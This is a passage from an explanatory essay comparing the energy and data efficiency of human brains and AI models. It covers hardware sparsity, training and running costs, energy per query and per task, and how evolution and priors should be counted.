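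Some kinds of sparsity do save energy on GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into large groups and sends each token through only a few of them. The chip can skip whole groups and still do dense arithmetic on the rest. NVIDIA (2026) used this approach for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. Pretraining it on about 20 trillion tokens would have taken roughly 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Apertus needed, although Nemotron has nearly eight times as many parameters. The brain skips individual neurons, which GPUs can't do as efficiently.

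Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of neurons, are designed to save energy by exploiting that kind of sparsity. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, computes only when a spike arrives. Zador and colleagues call the savings on sparse tasks "substantial" but don't give a measurement. They say wider use will require algorithms written for spikes from the start, because dense models with some connections removed don't suit these chips well.

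Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs in specialised jobs. The Australian company BrainChip already sells such a chip for low-power cameras and sensors. Some of these cameras are also brain-like, in that each pixel responds only when it detects a change. This saves power because most of a scene usually stays the same.

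### Mortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed tying algorithms more closely to hardware, an idea he called mortal computation. Manufacturers make digital chips behave identically, so a model's parameters work on any suitable chip and remain usable if one breaks. Hinton proposed giving up this interchangeability in exchange for hardware that is much cheaper to make and run.

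An analogue chip can multiply two numbers by applying a voltage to a component and measuring the current that flows through it. The voltage represents the input, and how easily the component conducts represents the parameter. Joining the wires adds the currents. This takes very little energy, but no two components are exactly alike. A network that learns on the device can adapt to these differences, but its parameters then won't work properly on another device. Its knowledge is therefore lost when the hardware fails, just as a person's knowledge is lost when they die.

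The approach has other drawbacks. The usual training method needs an accurate description of every calculation in the network, which isn't available if nobody knows exactly how the components behave. Hinton therefore looked for learning rules that don't need one. Knowledge is also hard to pass on, because a second device has to learn by imitating the first one's answers. With digital chips, engineers can put identical copies of a model on thousands of machines, train each copy on different data and combine what they learn.

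If the brain works like this, we can't assume that its algorithm would use as little energy on a GPU. We also can't infer that the algorithm is better, because the brain's low energy use may come from the combination of algorithm and hardware rather than from the algorithm alone.

Researchers could still study the algorithm separately by simulating an analogue device, including its noise, on a digital computer. The simulation would need extra operations and might use far more energy than the device, but it would show whether the learning rule needs less data. A rule that needs less data would be valuable even if it saved no energy.

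### Savings from software and savings from new chips

Some of the brain's ways of saving energy could reach AI through software, while others would need new hardware.

| Change | What it reduces | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Use only some groups of parameters for each token | Operations | Software |
| Keep chips busy | Energy per operation | Software |
| Process more inputs together | Energy per operation | Software, and enough inputs |
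| Use lower-precision numbers | Energy per operation | Software, and chips with suitable circuits |
| Skip individual inactive neurons | Operations | New algorithms and event-driven chips |
| Store parameters beside the arithmetic units | Energy per operation | New chips |
| Tolerate noise | Energy per operation | New chips, and algorithms that can cope with errors |

Keeping chips busy can make a large difference to energy use. When Morrison and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to reason by having it attempt problems and learn from the results, some GPUs generated the attempts while others updated the model. The GPUs doing the updates were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new attempts, but still averaged 130–220 watts. Better scheduling of attempts of different lengths avoided an estimated 54% waste.

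Lower numerical precision often reduces performance only slightly. NVIDIA did most of Nemotron's pretraining arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. It also tested 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the finished model, and their scores were within three points of each other on most tests.

On the H100, such changes could cut the energy per operation by an estimated factor of nearly six. Llama's training used about 2 pJ per operation. Running the chips at their peak speed throughout would have lowered that to 0.71 pJ, and using 8-bit numbers would have halved it to 0.35 pJ. The actual saving would be smaller, because no real training run reaches the peak.

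At the central estimate of 0.02 pJ per FLOP for the brain, a gap of about 18-fold would remain, and closing it would take better hardware. At the low estimate of the brain's operations, each operation uses 2 pJ, and the H100 would already use less energy per operation than the brain. Engineers can make some of these energy savings with software alone, but they don't reduce the number of operations, so they don't improve compute efficiency.

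Larger savings would probably have to come from chips and algorithms together. Zador and colleagues propose a goal, 10 to 20 years away, of building a machine that matches today's large AI clusters on less than a kilowatt. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^20 FLOP/s. To match that speed on a kilowatt, a machine could use only 0.00001 pJ per operation, about 70,000 times less than an H100 uses at its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. That is only about five times the minimum that Landauer's principle allows for the multiplication circuits in today's chips. It would be more realistic to get the same results from far fewer operations, on chips that save energy when they skip operations.

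## Are training costs being compared with running costs?

A person and an AI system each have a training cost and a running cost, so anyone comparing brains with AI has four costs to choose from.

| | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 5.6 megawatt-hours (MWh) and about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years | 20 watts and about 10^15 FLOP/s |
| AI | 21.6 GWh and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B | About 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) and 10^14 FLOP for an ordinary chatbot reply |

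Each column compares energy used for the same purpose, either training or running. Training Llama took 3,900 times as much energy as a brain uses in 30 years, and a chatbot reply takes about as much as a brain uses in a minute.

Comparing one system's training energy with the other's running energy can make either look absurdly wasteful, so it doesn't show which is more efficient. Llama's training used 45 million times as much energy as a brain uses in a day. But a brain uses 19 million times as much energy in 30 years as a chatbot uses for one reply.

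A brain learns while it works, so its training energy is its running power multiplied by 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. That total includes the energy the brain uses while the person eats, talks and sleeps.

### Comparing a training run with a day of brain activity

*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) makes one of the diagonal comparisons. It contrasts the gigawatt-hours needed to train a language model with the less than one kilowatt-hour (kWh) the brain uses per day. It calls the brain's figure "a million times smaller", even after allowing for models training for months and people for years.

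The arithmetic doesn't support that allowance. One GWh is a million kWh, so the factor of a million comes from comparing a whole training run with a single day of the brain's energy use. A training run of 1 GWh uses only about 180 times as much energy as a brain uses in 30 years. A ratio of a million would require a run of 5,600 GWh.

The claim is closer to the truth as a comparison of power. If Llama's training had lasted three months, its GPUs would have drawn an average of 10 megawatts, or 500,000 times as much as a brain. But spreading the same training over 30 years would cut the average power 120-fold without changing the total energy used.

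In a post on the forum LessWrong, Jesse complained that people who call brains more efficient usually compare the energy used for training with the power used for running, which "don't even have the same units".

### Altman's 20 years of food

Altman's remark about 20 years of food is a fair reply to this kind of comparison. If we count the energy an AI model uses to learn, we should also count the energy a person uses to learn. He was also right to suggest comparing the energy each uses to answer a question once both are trained.

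However, food powers the whole body. At 100 watts, a body uses 17.5 MWh in 20 years, five times as much as its brain. If we also count the whole data centre, training Llama took 45 GWh by the earlier estimate, about 2,600 times as much as the body uses in those 20 years.

Jesse argued that we should also count the sunlight needed to grow a person's food, because crops and livestock capture solar energy far less efficiently than solar panels do. A commenter replied that nobody counts the inefficiency of solar panels against a computer chip, so it is unfair to count the inefficiency of the gut against the brain.

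In the fuller quotation in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman*, Altman said that producing a person also took "the very widespread evolution of the hundred billion people that have ever lived". If each of them had eaten for 20 years, their food would have supplied as much energy as 80 million Llama training runs. If evolution counts as training at all, that energy should be divided among the eight billion people alive today, which comes to about 12 of those lives each. AI depends on the same ancestors, since they developed the languages and much of the knowledge that models learn from.

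### Comparing operations in training and running

The picture also depends on the column when we count operations instead of energy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives full figures for a family of models released in November 2026. The largest uses 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token. It trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then on another 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen ones. The usual rule gives:

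6 × 2.36 × 10^10 parameters × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 2.4 times the central estimate for a brain over 30 years. The ratio is 240 with the low estimate for the brain and about 1/40 with the high one. The result is typical of large open models that use only some of their parameters at a time. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters that was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

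K2-Horizon's total leaves out the later stages of training and the work of producing the training text. AI models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of that text. If a model the size of K2-Horizon wrote them, that took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth as much as the training. The brain's total likewise leaves out the efforts of parents and teachers.

Running the model takes two operations per active parameter for each token, or 4.7 × 10^10 FLOP. A person reads about 240 words a minute, or roughly five tokens per second. At that speed the model performs 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 1/4,200 of the brain's 10^15. *Kimi K3*, the specification page for a larger model, lists 104 billion active parameters. That model would need about 10^12 FLOP/s, 1/1,000 of the brain's rate.

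K2-Horizon therefore takes more operations than a brain to train but far fewer to run. The difference comes from the amount of text. A person reading nonstop for 10^9 seconds would read five billion tokens. The model trained on 3,400 times as many, and training takes three times as many operations per token as running. Multiplying 3,400 by 3 and dividing by 4,200 gives the same training ratio of 2.4.

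The comparison of running compute favors the model because the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s also covers seeing, moving and everything else the person does while reading. The comparison is also based on both processing the same number of words, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, may generate thousands of tokens for a reply of a few sentences.

### Energy per query

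Since 2025, companies and researchers have published enough figures to check Altman's claim that AI has probably caught up on energy per answer. Google reported a median of 0.24 Wh for a request to its Gemini chatbot, and Altman gave an average of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, estimates the energy use of large models that anyone can download, assuming they run on busy servers, and compiles measurements by others. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning.

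| Query | Energy | Time a brain takes to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, median (Google) | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Large open model, typically 300 tokens of output (Microsoft estimate) | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds |
| ChatGPT, average (OpenAI) | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Large open model, typically 5,000 tokens of output (Microsoft estimate) | 3.9 Wh | 12 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1, about 11,300 tokens of output (measured by the ML.ENERGY benchmark) | 7.5 Wh | 22 minutes |
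| GPT-5, long prompt with high reasoning (outside estimate) | 33.8 Wh | 1 hour 40 minutes |

These figures support Altman for work that takes a person more than a minute or so, such as drafting a few paragraphs. When a person can answer in a few seconds, the brain uses less energy. For a hard problem, the result depends on how long the model reasons and how long the person would need.

Many published estimates are too high because researchers tested models on servers that handled few requests at once. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that they are too high by a factor of 4 to 20. For one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a test without batching gave about 1 Wh per query, while a test under realistic conditions gave about 0.05 Wh.

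This effect also makes small models use more energy than their size suggests. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a reasoning model with only four billion parameters, running on a consumer GPU, used 3,590 joules (1 Wh) per prompt, about three times OpenAI's average for ChatGPT. It used 36 times as much energy as a non-reasoning model with half a billion parameters, because it generated nearly four times as many tokens and each token took more computation.

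### Energy per finished task

Energy per query can be misleading, because a model may need many queries to finish a job and may still get it wrong. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes dividing all the energy used, including on failures, by the number of successes. In its tests, one model finished every task but got only 76% right, so dividing by finished tasks would have understated the energy per success by about a quarter.

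Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, measured the energy AI models used on 220 tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments such as building a web page or preparing accounts. They also had records of how long human experts took. An AI judge compared each result with an expert's, and a win or a tie counted as a success. Their best model, GLM 5.2, used an average of 0.43 megajoules (119 Wh) per task, which is as much as a brain uses in six hours.

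The table below applies their data to three occupations, with five tasks each. It assumes 20 watts for a brain and 100 watts for a body. The expert times are averages for the tasks on which GLM succeeded.

| | Software developers | Lawyers | Factory supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM's energy per attempt | 99 Wh | 103 Wh | 153 Wh |
| Successes | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GLM's energy per success | 123 Wh | 171 Wh | 382 Wh |
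| Expert's time | 3.7 hours | 1.3 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Expert's brain | 73 Wh | 26 Wh | 181 Wh |
| Expert's whole body | 367 Wh | 131 Wh | 904 Wh |

GLM used 1.7 to 6.5 times as much energy as the expert's brain across the three occupations, but less than the expert's whole body in two of them. A developer's 30-watt laptop would use 110 Wh in the same time, nearly as much as GLM used per success.

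These results are approximate. With five tasks per occupation, one more failure would change them considerably. In a check of 32 comparisons, human experts agreed with the AI judge on only 23. The measurements cover processors and memory but not the data centre's cooling. The results also depend on the standard used, because GLM matched unaided experts about twice as often as it matched experts who had used AI.

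GLM is still far more efficient than the brain when measured in operations. 99 Wh is enough for 1.8 × 10^17 operations at 2 pJ per FLOP, the average for Llama's training. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 3.7 hours performs 1.3 × 10^19, about 75 times as many. GLM nevertheless uses slightly more energy per attempt because, on these assumptions, its chips use 100 times as much energy per operation as the brain.

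Other studies of whole tasks measure time, money or emissions. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that AI agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed. Across all the tasks, agents built with open-source software cost 90–96% less than human workers. But savings in time and money don't show that the agents used less energy. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites its author's earlier research, which found that using language models for software development probably emits about ten times as much carbon dioxide as doing comparable work by hand.

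### An early comparison of writing and illustration

The best-known study to reach the opposite conclusion about emissions is an older one, *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024). It estimated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person for each page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less for each illustration. Emissions include several greenhouse gases, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

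Most of the gap comes from what the study counts on the human side. Tomlinson and colleagues took a US resident's total emissions for a year, about 15 tonnes, and charged the writer for the share that fell within the writing time. At 300 words per hour, a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes and comes to 1,400 grams. That includes a share of the writer's driving, heating and everything else. For ChatGPT they counted 2.2 grams per query, including a share of training. (These two figures give a ratio of about 640, though the paper reports 1,100.)

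A writer's car and home still produce emissions when a chatbot writes the page. If we count only the writer's laptop, which the study puts at 27 grams, the ratio of human to AI emissions falls to about 12. If we count emissions the way the study does, a person who takes a minute to type a request is responsible for 30 grams, many times more than the AI that answers it.

Tomlinson and colleagues stated the boundaries of their study. They left out the engineers who built the AI, which they compared to leaving out the writer's parents. In 2024, IS4IE, a society of industrial ecologists, published *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. The article criticised the study's method but noted that the criticism was "not directed at the results themselves". The study's figures are also out of date, since they describe the ChatGPT of early 2023.

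### Spreading training over many copies

Tomlinson and colleagues divided the emissions from training by the number of queries the model would answer. This is called amortisation, and it works the same way for energy:

energy per answer = training energy ÷ number of answers + running energy per answer

Training Llama would add 21.6 Wh to the energy used per answer if the model answered a billion questions, but only 0.02 Wh if it answered a trillion. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on how much use it assumes. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI retrained ChatGPT every month and that ChatGPT answered 10 million queries per day. Under those assumptions, training made up more than 80% of its emissions. By contrast, *TokenPowerBench* (2025) cites a 2019 Amazon report that attributed over 90% of the energy to running models.

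People can't spread the energy used for learning in this way, because each person has to be taught separately. A brain uses 3.5 MWh in its first 20 years. If the person then works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years, that adds about 49 Wh to each working hour, on top of the 20 Wh the brain uses during that hour. The software developer's brain energy per task would rise from 73 Wh to about 250 Wh. If training accounts for 10% of GLM's energy, its figure rises from 123 to 137 Wh, so the brain uses less energy per task only when training is left out.

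A commenter on Jesse's post took this argument further. Producing a world champion at the board game Go requires training thousands of children, nearly all of whom fall short, and the champion stays on top for perhaps ten years. One training run produces a program that plays better and never declines. Another commenter objected that Go players also learn to cook, file their taxes and do much else, so we shouldn't count their whole upbringing as training for Go.

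Amortisation affects what AI's work costs, but it isn't evidence about the learning algorithm. If surgeons could copy a trained brain into a thousand bodies, each copy would bear a thousandth of the cost of its education, even though the original had learned in the same way and from the same experience. Likewise, if a company had to train a new model for every customer, its costs would rise sharply while its algorithm stayed the same. AI developers can spread the cost because digital chips are interchangeable, which is an advantage of the hardware.

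### Trading training for running

Developers can also move costs between training and running. If a model with *N* active parameters trains on *D* tokens and then processes *T* tokens for its users, the total number of operations is:

total = 6*ND* + 2*NT*

Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use (*T*) as in training (*D*), running it has taken more computation than training it. For the largest K2-Horizon model, that threshold is 51 trillion tokens. A company that expects heavy use can save computation overall by training a smaller model for longer.

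K2-Horizon's seven-billion-parameter model, for instance, was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. By that rule, the developers could have used the same computation to train a better model with about 87 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. But running that model would take over 12 times as many operations per token.

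Developers can also make up for less training by using more computation when the model runs, having it reason for longer or try a problem several times. When Zeinali and colleagues gave GLM four attempts at each task, its energy use rose from 0.43 to 1.76 megajoules. The value of its successful work rose by 26%, assuming someone could pick out the good attempts. People face a similar choice between memorising the multiplication tables, which lets them answer at once, and working out the answer each time.

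Because of this trade, a low running cost may only mean that the developer spent more on training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro before the final stages of training. It uses 8 or 16 billion active parameters, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion, and its developers partly credit better training data. The model needs far fewer operations per token, but whether its training also took less computation depends on how many tokens it was trained on.

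Two other K2-Horizon models give a clearer example of a real saving in computation, because they trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The dense model uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, while the sparse model uses fewer than five billion of its 36 billion. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points on every benchmark, using about a seventh as many operations per token in both training and running.

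## How should abilities inherited from evolution be counted?

The estimates of 10^24 FLOP for the brain over 30 years and Patel's 200 million tokens both count from birth. But a person is born with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas most neural networks start with random weights. People may therefore learn quickly because of what they inherit rather than because their learning algorithm is better.

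### How a prior saves data

Suppose a learner has to work out which of a million possible rules governs a game. The right rule predicts every outcome, while each wrong rule has a 50% chance of predicting any one outcome correctly. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each example on average doubles the odds in favour of the right rule:

odds after *n* examples = starting odds × 2^*n*

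A learner who considers all the rules equally likely starts with odds of about one to a million for the right rule. To be 99% sure, or reach odds of 99 to 1, the learner needs 27 examples. A learner who has played similar games and gives the right rule a 10% chance from the start needs only 10.

| Starting probability of the right rule | Examples needed to be 99% sure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (useful experience) | 10 |
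| 1 in a million (no idea) | 27 |
| 1 in a trillion (misleading experience) | 47 |

All three learners use the same algorithm, but someone who saw only the number of examples might conclude that the learner who needed 10 had a better algorithm.

### Three ways to count evolution

Some people count evolution as training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her estimates assumed that it would take as much as all the brains in our ancestry had performed:

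10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and counted computation over roughly the time that nervous systems have existed. By this count, the 10^26 FLOP used to train a leading language model is a quadrillionth (10^-15) of the computation it took to produce a person. Even if that computation were divided equally among the eight billion people alive today, each person's share would be about 10^31 FLOP, or 100,000 training runs.

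The total may be too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that it includes the animals' neurons but not the world they lived in, which anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. He estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Simulating one such world for all the animals would add almost nothing to the total, but simulating one for each of 10^21 worms would raise it to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. A realistic planet could also take far more computation than Minecraft.

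A more basic problem is that animals don't pass on what they learn. A worm may spend its life learning where the food is, but its offspring inherit only its genes. Its life affects natural selection only through the number of offspring it has. Most of the 10^41 FLOP therefore went into running the animals, so adding it to a person's training compute mixes up training and running.

Evolution can also be counted as a search for a good design. A commenter on *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum post, compared it to a search over network layouts, training settings and reward functions (the rules that determine what a learner finds rewarding). In this view, the cortex starts life as an untrained learning system, while the brainstem contains ready-made reflexes such as vomiting. Another commenter objected that the brain's folds and its wiring from the eyes limit what it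 can learn so strongly that evolution in effect supplies a pretrained model. The reply was that an image-recognition network's layout also limits what it can learn, but nobody calls choosing a layout pretraining. The objector then agreed that evolution doesn't supply working synapse strengths.

If evolution is a search, its counterpart in AI is research, which covers all the designs that people have tried, including the ones that failed. We can then compare a person's lifetime with a single training run.

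Cotra also estimated how much computation AI developers might need for a search of this kind. She assumed that they could describe a suitable learner with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and that testing each candidate would take between one and 32 years of simulated experience. Her median estimate was about 10^33 FLOP, according to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI. This is an estimate of the computation needed with 2020 training methods, not of the computation evolution used.

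A comparison can also leave evolution out altogether. This makes sense for estimating the resources needed to educate one more person or train one more model, because the design already exists and reusing it takes no extra resources. But it is misleading as an explanation of why people learn quickly, because it attributes all their abilities to learning after birth.

| How evolution counts | What the 10^26 FLOP training run is compared with | Result |
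|---|---|---|
| As training | 10^41 FLOP in ancestors' brains | AI used 10^15 times fewer operations |
| As a search for a design | 10^24 FLOP in one brain over 30 years, with evolution set against AI research | AI used 100 times as many operations, and a worse design may be part of the reason |
| Not at all | 10^24 FLOP in one brain over 30 years | AI used 100 times as many operations, and the whole difference seems to come from how each learns |

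(The factor of 100 depends on the central estimate of the brain's speed.)

Counting evolution as a search fits the biology best, since evolution passes on genes. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only a 10% weight in her forecast, and the lifetime estimate 5%. She expected transformative AI around 2050. A retrospective by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits her report with predicting the current AI boom but says a date that late "no longer seems plausible". If so, AI developers probably won't need anything close to 10^41 FLOP.

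### Taking people's priors away

Researchers can make a person's inherited abilities useless for a particular task, though they can't remove them. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and opens a door. They changed how things looked while keeping the layout, the goal and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

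| What the players saw | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures that made empty space look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same textures, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
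| All these cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the hardest version, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay because so many players gave up, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

Misleading cues slowed players more than having no cues. Players took 6.1 minutes when enemies and spikes looked like coins and ice cream and the key and door looked dangerous, compared with 4.3 minutes when these objects were plain blocks. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

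The altered games might have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested a program that learns by trial and error and gets extra reward for reaching situations it can't predict. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to how long the program took. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network is designed for images in which they do.

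These results show that priors matter a great deal but don't explain the whole gap. In the simplest comparison, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about four million with either. The change in graphics therefore reduced people's efficiency advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. Hiding all the cues in the larger game slowed people elevenfold. With the same slowdown in the small game, they would still have needed only about a hundredth as many key presses as the program.

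A better learning algorithm could explain the rest, but so could the priors that people kept. People still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left and that games have goals. The program's learning method also dates from 2017, and newer methods need much less play.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from evolution, because it measured everything adults brought to the game, whether they inherited it or learned it. People have to learn that keys open doors, for example. According to the research that Dubey and colleagues cite, infants have a basic notion of objects at two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months.

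### Giving a program human-like priors

The opposite experiment is to give a machine some of the knowledge people start with. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) did this with a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some of them chase or avoid others, that things happen when objects touch, and that the player wins or loses when no objects of a certain kind are left.

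Within those assumptions, EMPA has to learn the rules of each game. It starts with every allowed set of rules equally likely and discards those that don't fit its observations. To learn faster, it plans to bring together objects it hasn't yet seen touch. It also uses the most likely rules to simulate the game and plan how to win.

With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, or about 2^125, so 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations would be enough to identify one. A learner that can find such observations doesn't need thousands of hours of play.

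Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 Atari-style games. Twenty people played each game, and every object was a plain coloured block, so players could not tell from its appearance what it did. The researchers measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. A player who finished all five levels in 1,000 steps would score 0.005.

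On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's score was between a tenth and ten times the human score. Double DQN, a well-known program that learns games with a neural network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on *Zelda*, people and EMPA finished within 500 steps, while Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and still hadn't won the fifth after a million.

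In a *LessWrong* discussion that included Byrnes, one commenter objected that this experiment doesn't show how much data deep learning needs, because EMPA isn't a deep-learning system (one that learns with many-layered neural networks). Another replied that the experiment shows how much of people's efficiency comes from priors, because a fairly ordinary learning method caught up with people once it had good priors.

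The objection is right that EMPA doesn't show that a neural network with the same priors would learn as fast. EMPA's priors also fit the games unusually well, because it describes rules in the language programmers used to write the games. It receives a list of objects and their locations, so it never has to learn to see. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not work as well in a less tidy world.

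EMPA relies on planned exploration as well as a prior. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced the planned exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed at many of the games. Its success is therefore strong evidence that a program can learn these games about as fast as people do, but weaker evidence that priors alone explain how people do it.

### Is the genome too small?

One argument against explaining the gap with inherited knowledge is that the genome can't hold very much. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that leading models take up terabytes, while he puts the human genome at three gigabytes. Cotra's figure is smaller, at 750 megabytes. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so each holds two bits, for a total of six billion bits.

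A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits each, as much as 2,700 human genomes. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, even if it describes nothing else in the body. It therefore can't specify each synapse's strength, which is a good reason not to think of a newborn's brain as a pretrained language model.

But a short instruction can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million possible connections. If each connection is either on or off, and each example supplies one bit of information, finding the right settings takes about a million examples. A one-sentence rule, that every output must use the same pattern of connections shifted to its own position, leaves only 1,000 settings to learn and cuts the data a thousandfold. Image-recognition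 networks have a similar rule built into their layout.

Genome size is also a weak indicator of the abilities a genome supports. Cotra notes that mice and people have about the same number of base pairs.

Inherited drives can be compact too. A programmer can write a drive to seek out new situations in a few lines of code. It helps with games that give no reward until the player has completed a long sequence of steps, which are very hard to learn by trial and error. The post that prompted the *LessWrong* discussion cites Agent57, which used rewards for novelty and beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection. However, that test measured final performance, not how much play Agent57 needed to reach it.

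In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the AI researcher suggests that emotions play a similar role. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever infers that people evolved a way to judge how well things are going before they know the final result, which would let them learn from each step. A single remembered case is weak evidence, but if he is right, something fairly simple could affect almost everything a person learns.

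Patel accepts part of this. He thinks evolution probably found good training settings and loss functions (measures of error that a learner tries to reduce), while the learning itself happens after birth. The genome argument therefore rules out counting evolution as a stored set of trained parameters, but evolution can still be counted as a search for a design.

Such a design might still be hard to find, since people can take decades to discover an algorithm that fits on one page. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, also seems to doubt that drives explain much of the gap. He thinks the main missing piece is a learning method that nobody has discovered yet.

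### Skills that evolution never selected for

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing, hearing and moving. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough for driving, though he had seen little of the world beyond his parents' house. But mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved to do them. If people learn those quickly as well, he argues, they may have "better machine learning, period".

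This is a good argument against a separate inherited prior for each skill, but not against inheritance in general, because a better learning method would also come from evolution. Under the search view, Sutskever's claim is that evolution found a general learning method, which would interest AI developers more than a built-in talent for walking.

New skills also build on older abilities. A student of geometry already has a sense of space, and a student of programming already understands instructions, sequences and goals. People invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, and probably dropped many versions that were too hard to learn. A subject can therefore be new to evolution and still suit the human mind. A fairer test would use a task unlike anything people already know, and the hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' game comes closest. People did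 badly at it, though probably much better than the program would have.

Patel also argues that even if AI needs trillions of tokens to catch up with what evolution and childhood give people, that doesn't explain why each further skill takes so much data. An educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for a single skill, and the model may then attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times.

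This is harder to answer than the genome argument because both learners have extensive priors. An experienced programmer learning another language already knows about variables, loops and errors, and so does a pretrained model. To measure the difference in their efficiency, we have to treat the model's earlier learning the same way as the person's.

### Pretraining is a prior too

A pretrained model's parameters are its prior for any task that comes after pretraining. An adult learning something new is therefore most comparable to a pretrained model learning from its prompt, the text that a user gives it.

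| Person | AI system |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Research into network layouts and training methods |
| Childhood and schooling | Pretraining |
| An adult reading a manual | A trained model with the manual in its prompt |

In the last row, the gap in data can almost disappear. Leading models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after one pass through its documentation, or follow a new notation after a single example. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the text in the prompt changes how it computes the answer. If a programmer and a model each learn to use a tool from the same 5,000-token manual, they have needed the same amount of new data.

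We can't treat pretraining as part of the model's prior while counting childhood as part of the person's training. If we're measuring what it takes to reach adult ability from birth or from random parameters, we should count both, and the model needs far more text. We should leave both out if we're measuring how quickly a trained learner picks up something new.

Unlike an adult learner, a model that learns from a manual in its prompt can't use what it learned once the manual is removed. Making the skill permanent requires changing the parameters, which is the step that involves the hundreds of experts. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for lasting skills than for quick ones. Some of the expense may also arise because companies want a model that performs reliably for millions of customers, and a person who has just learned a programming language isn't that reliable either.

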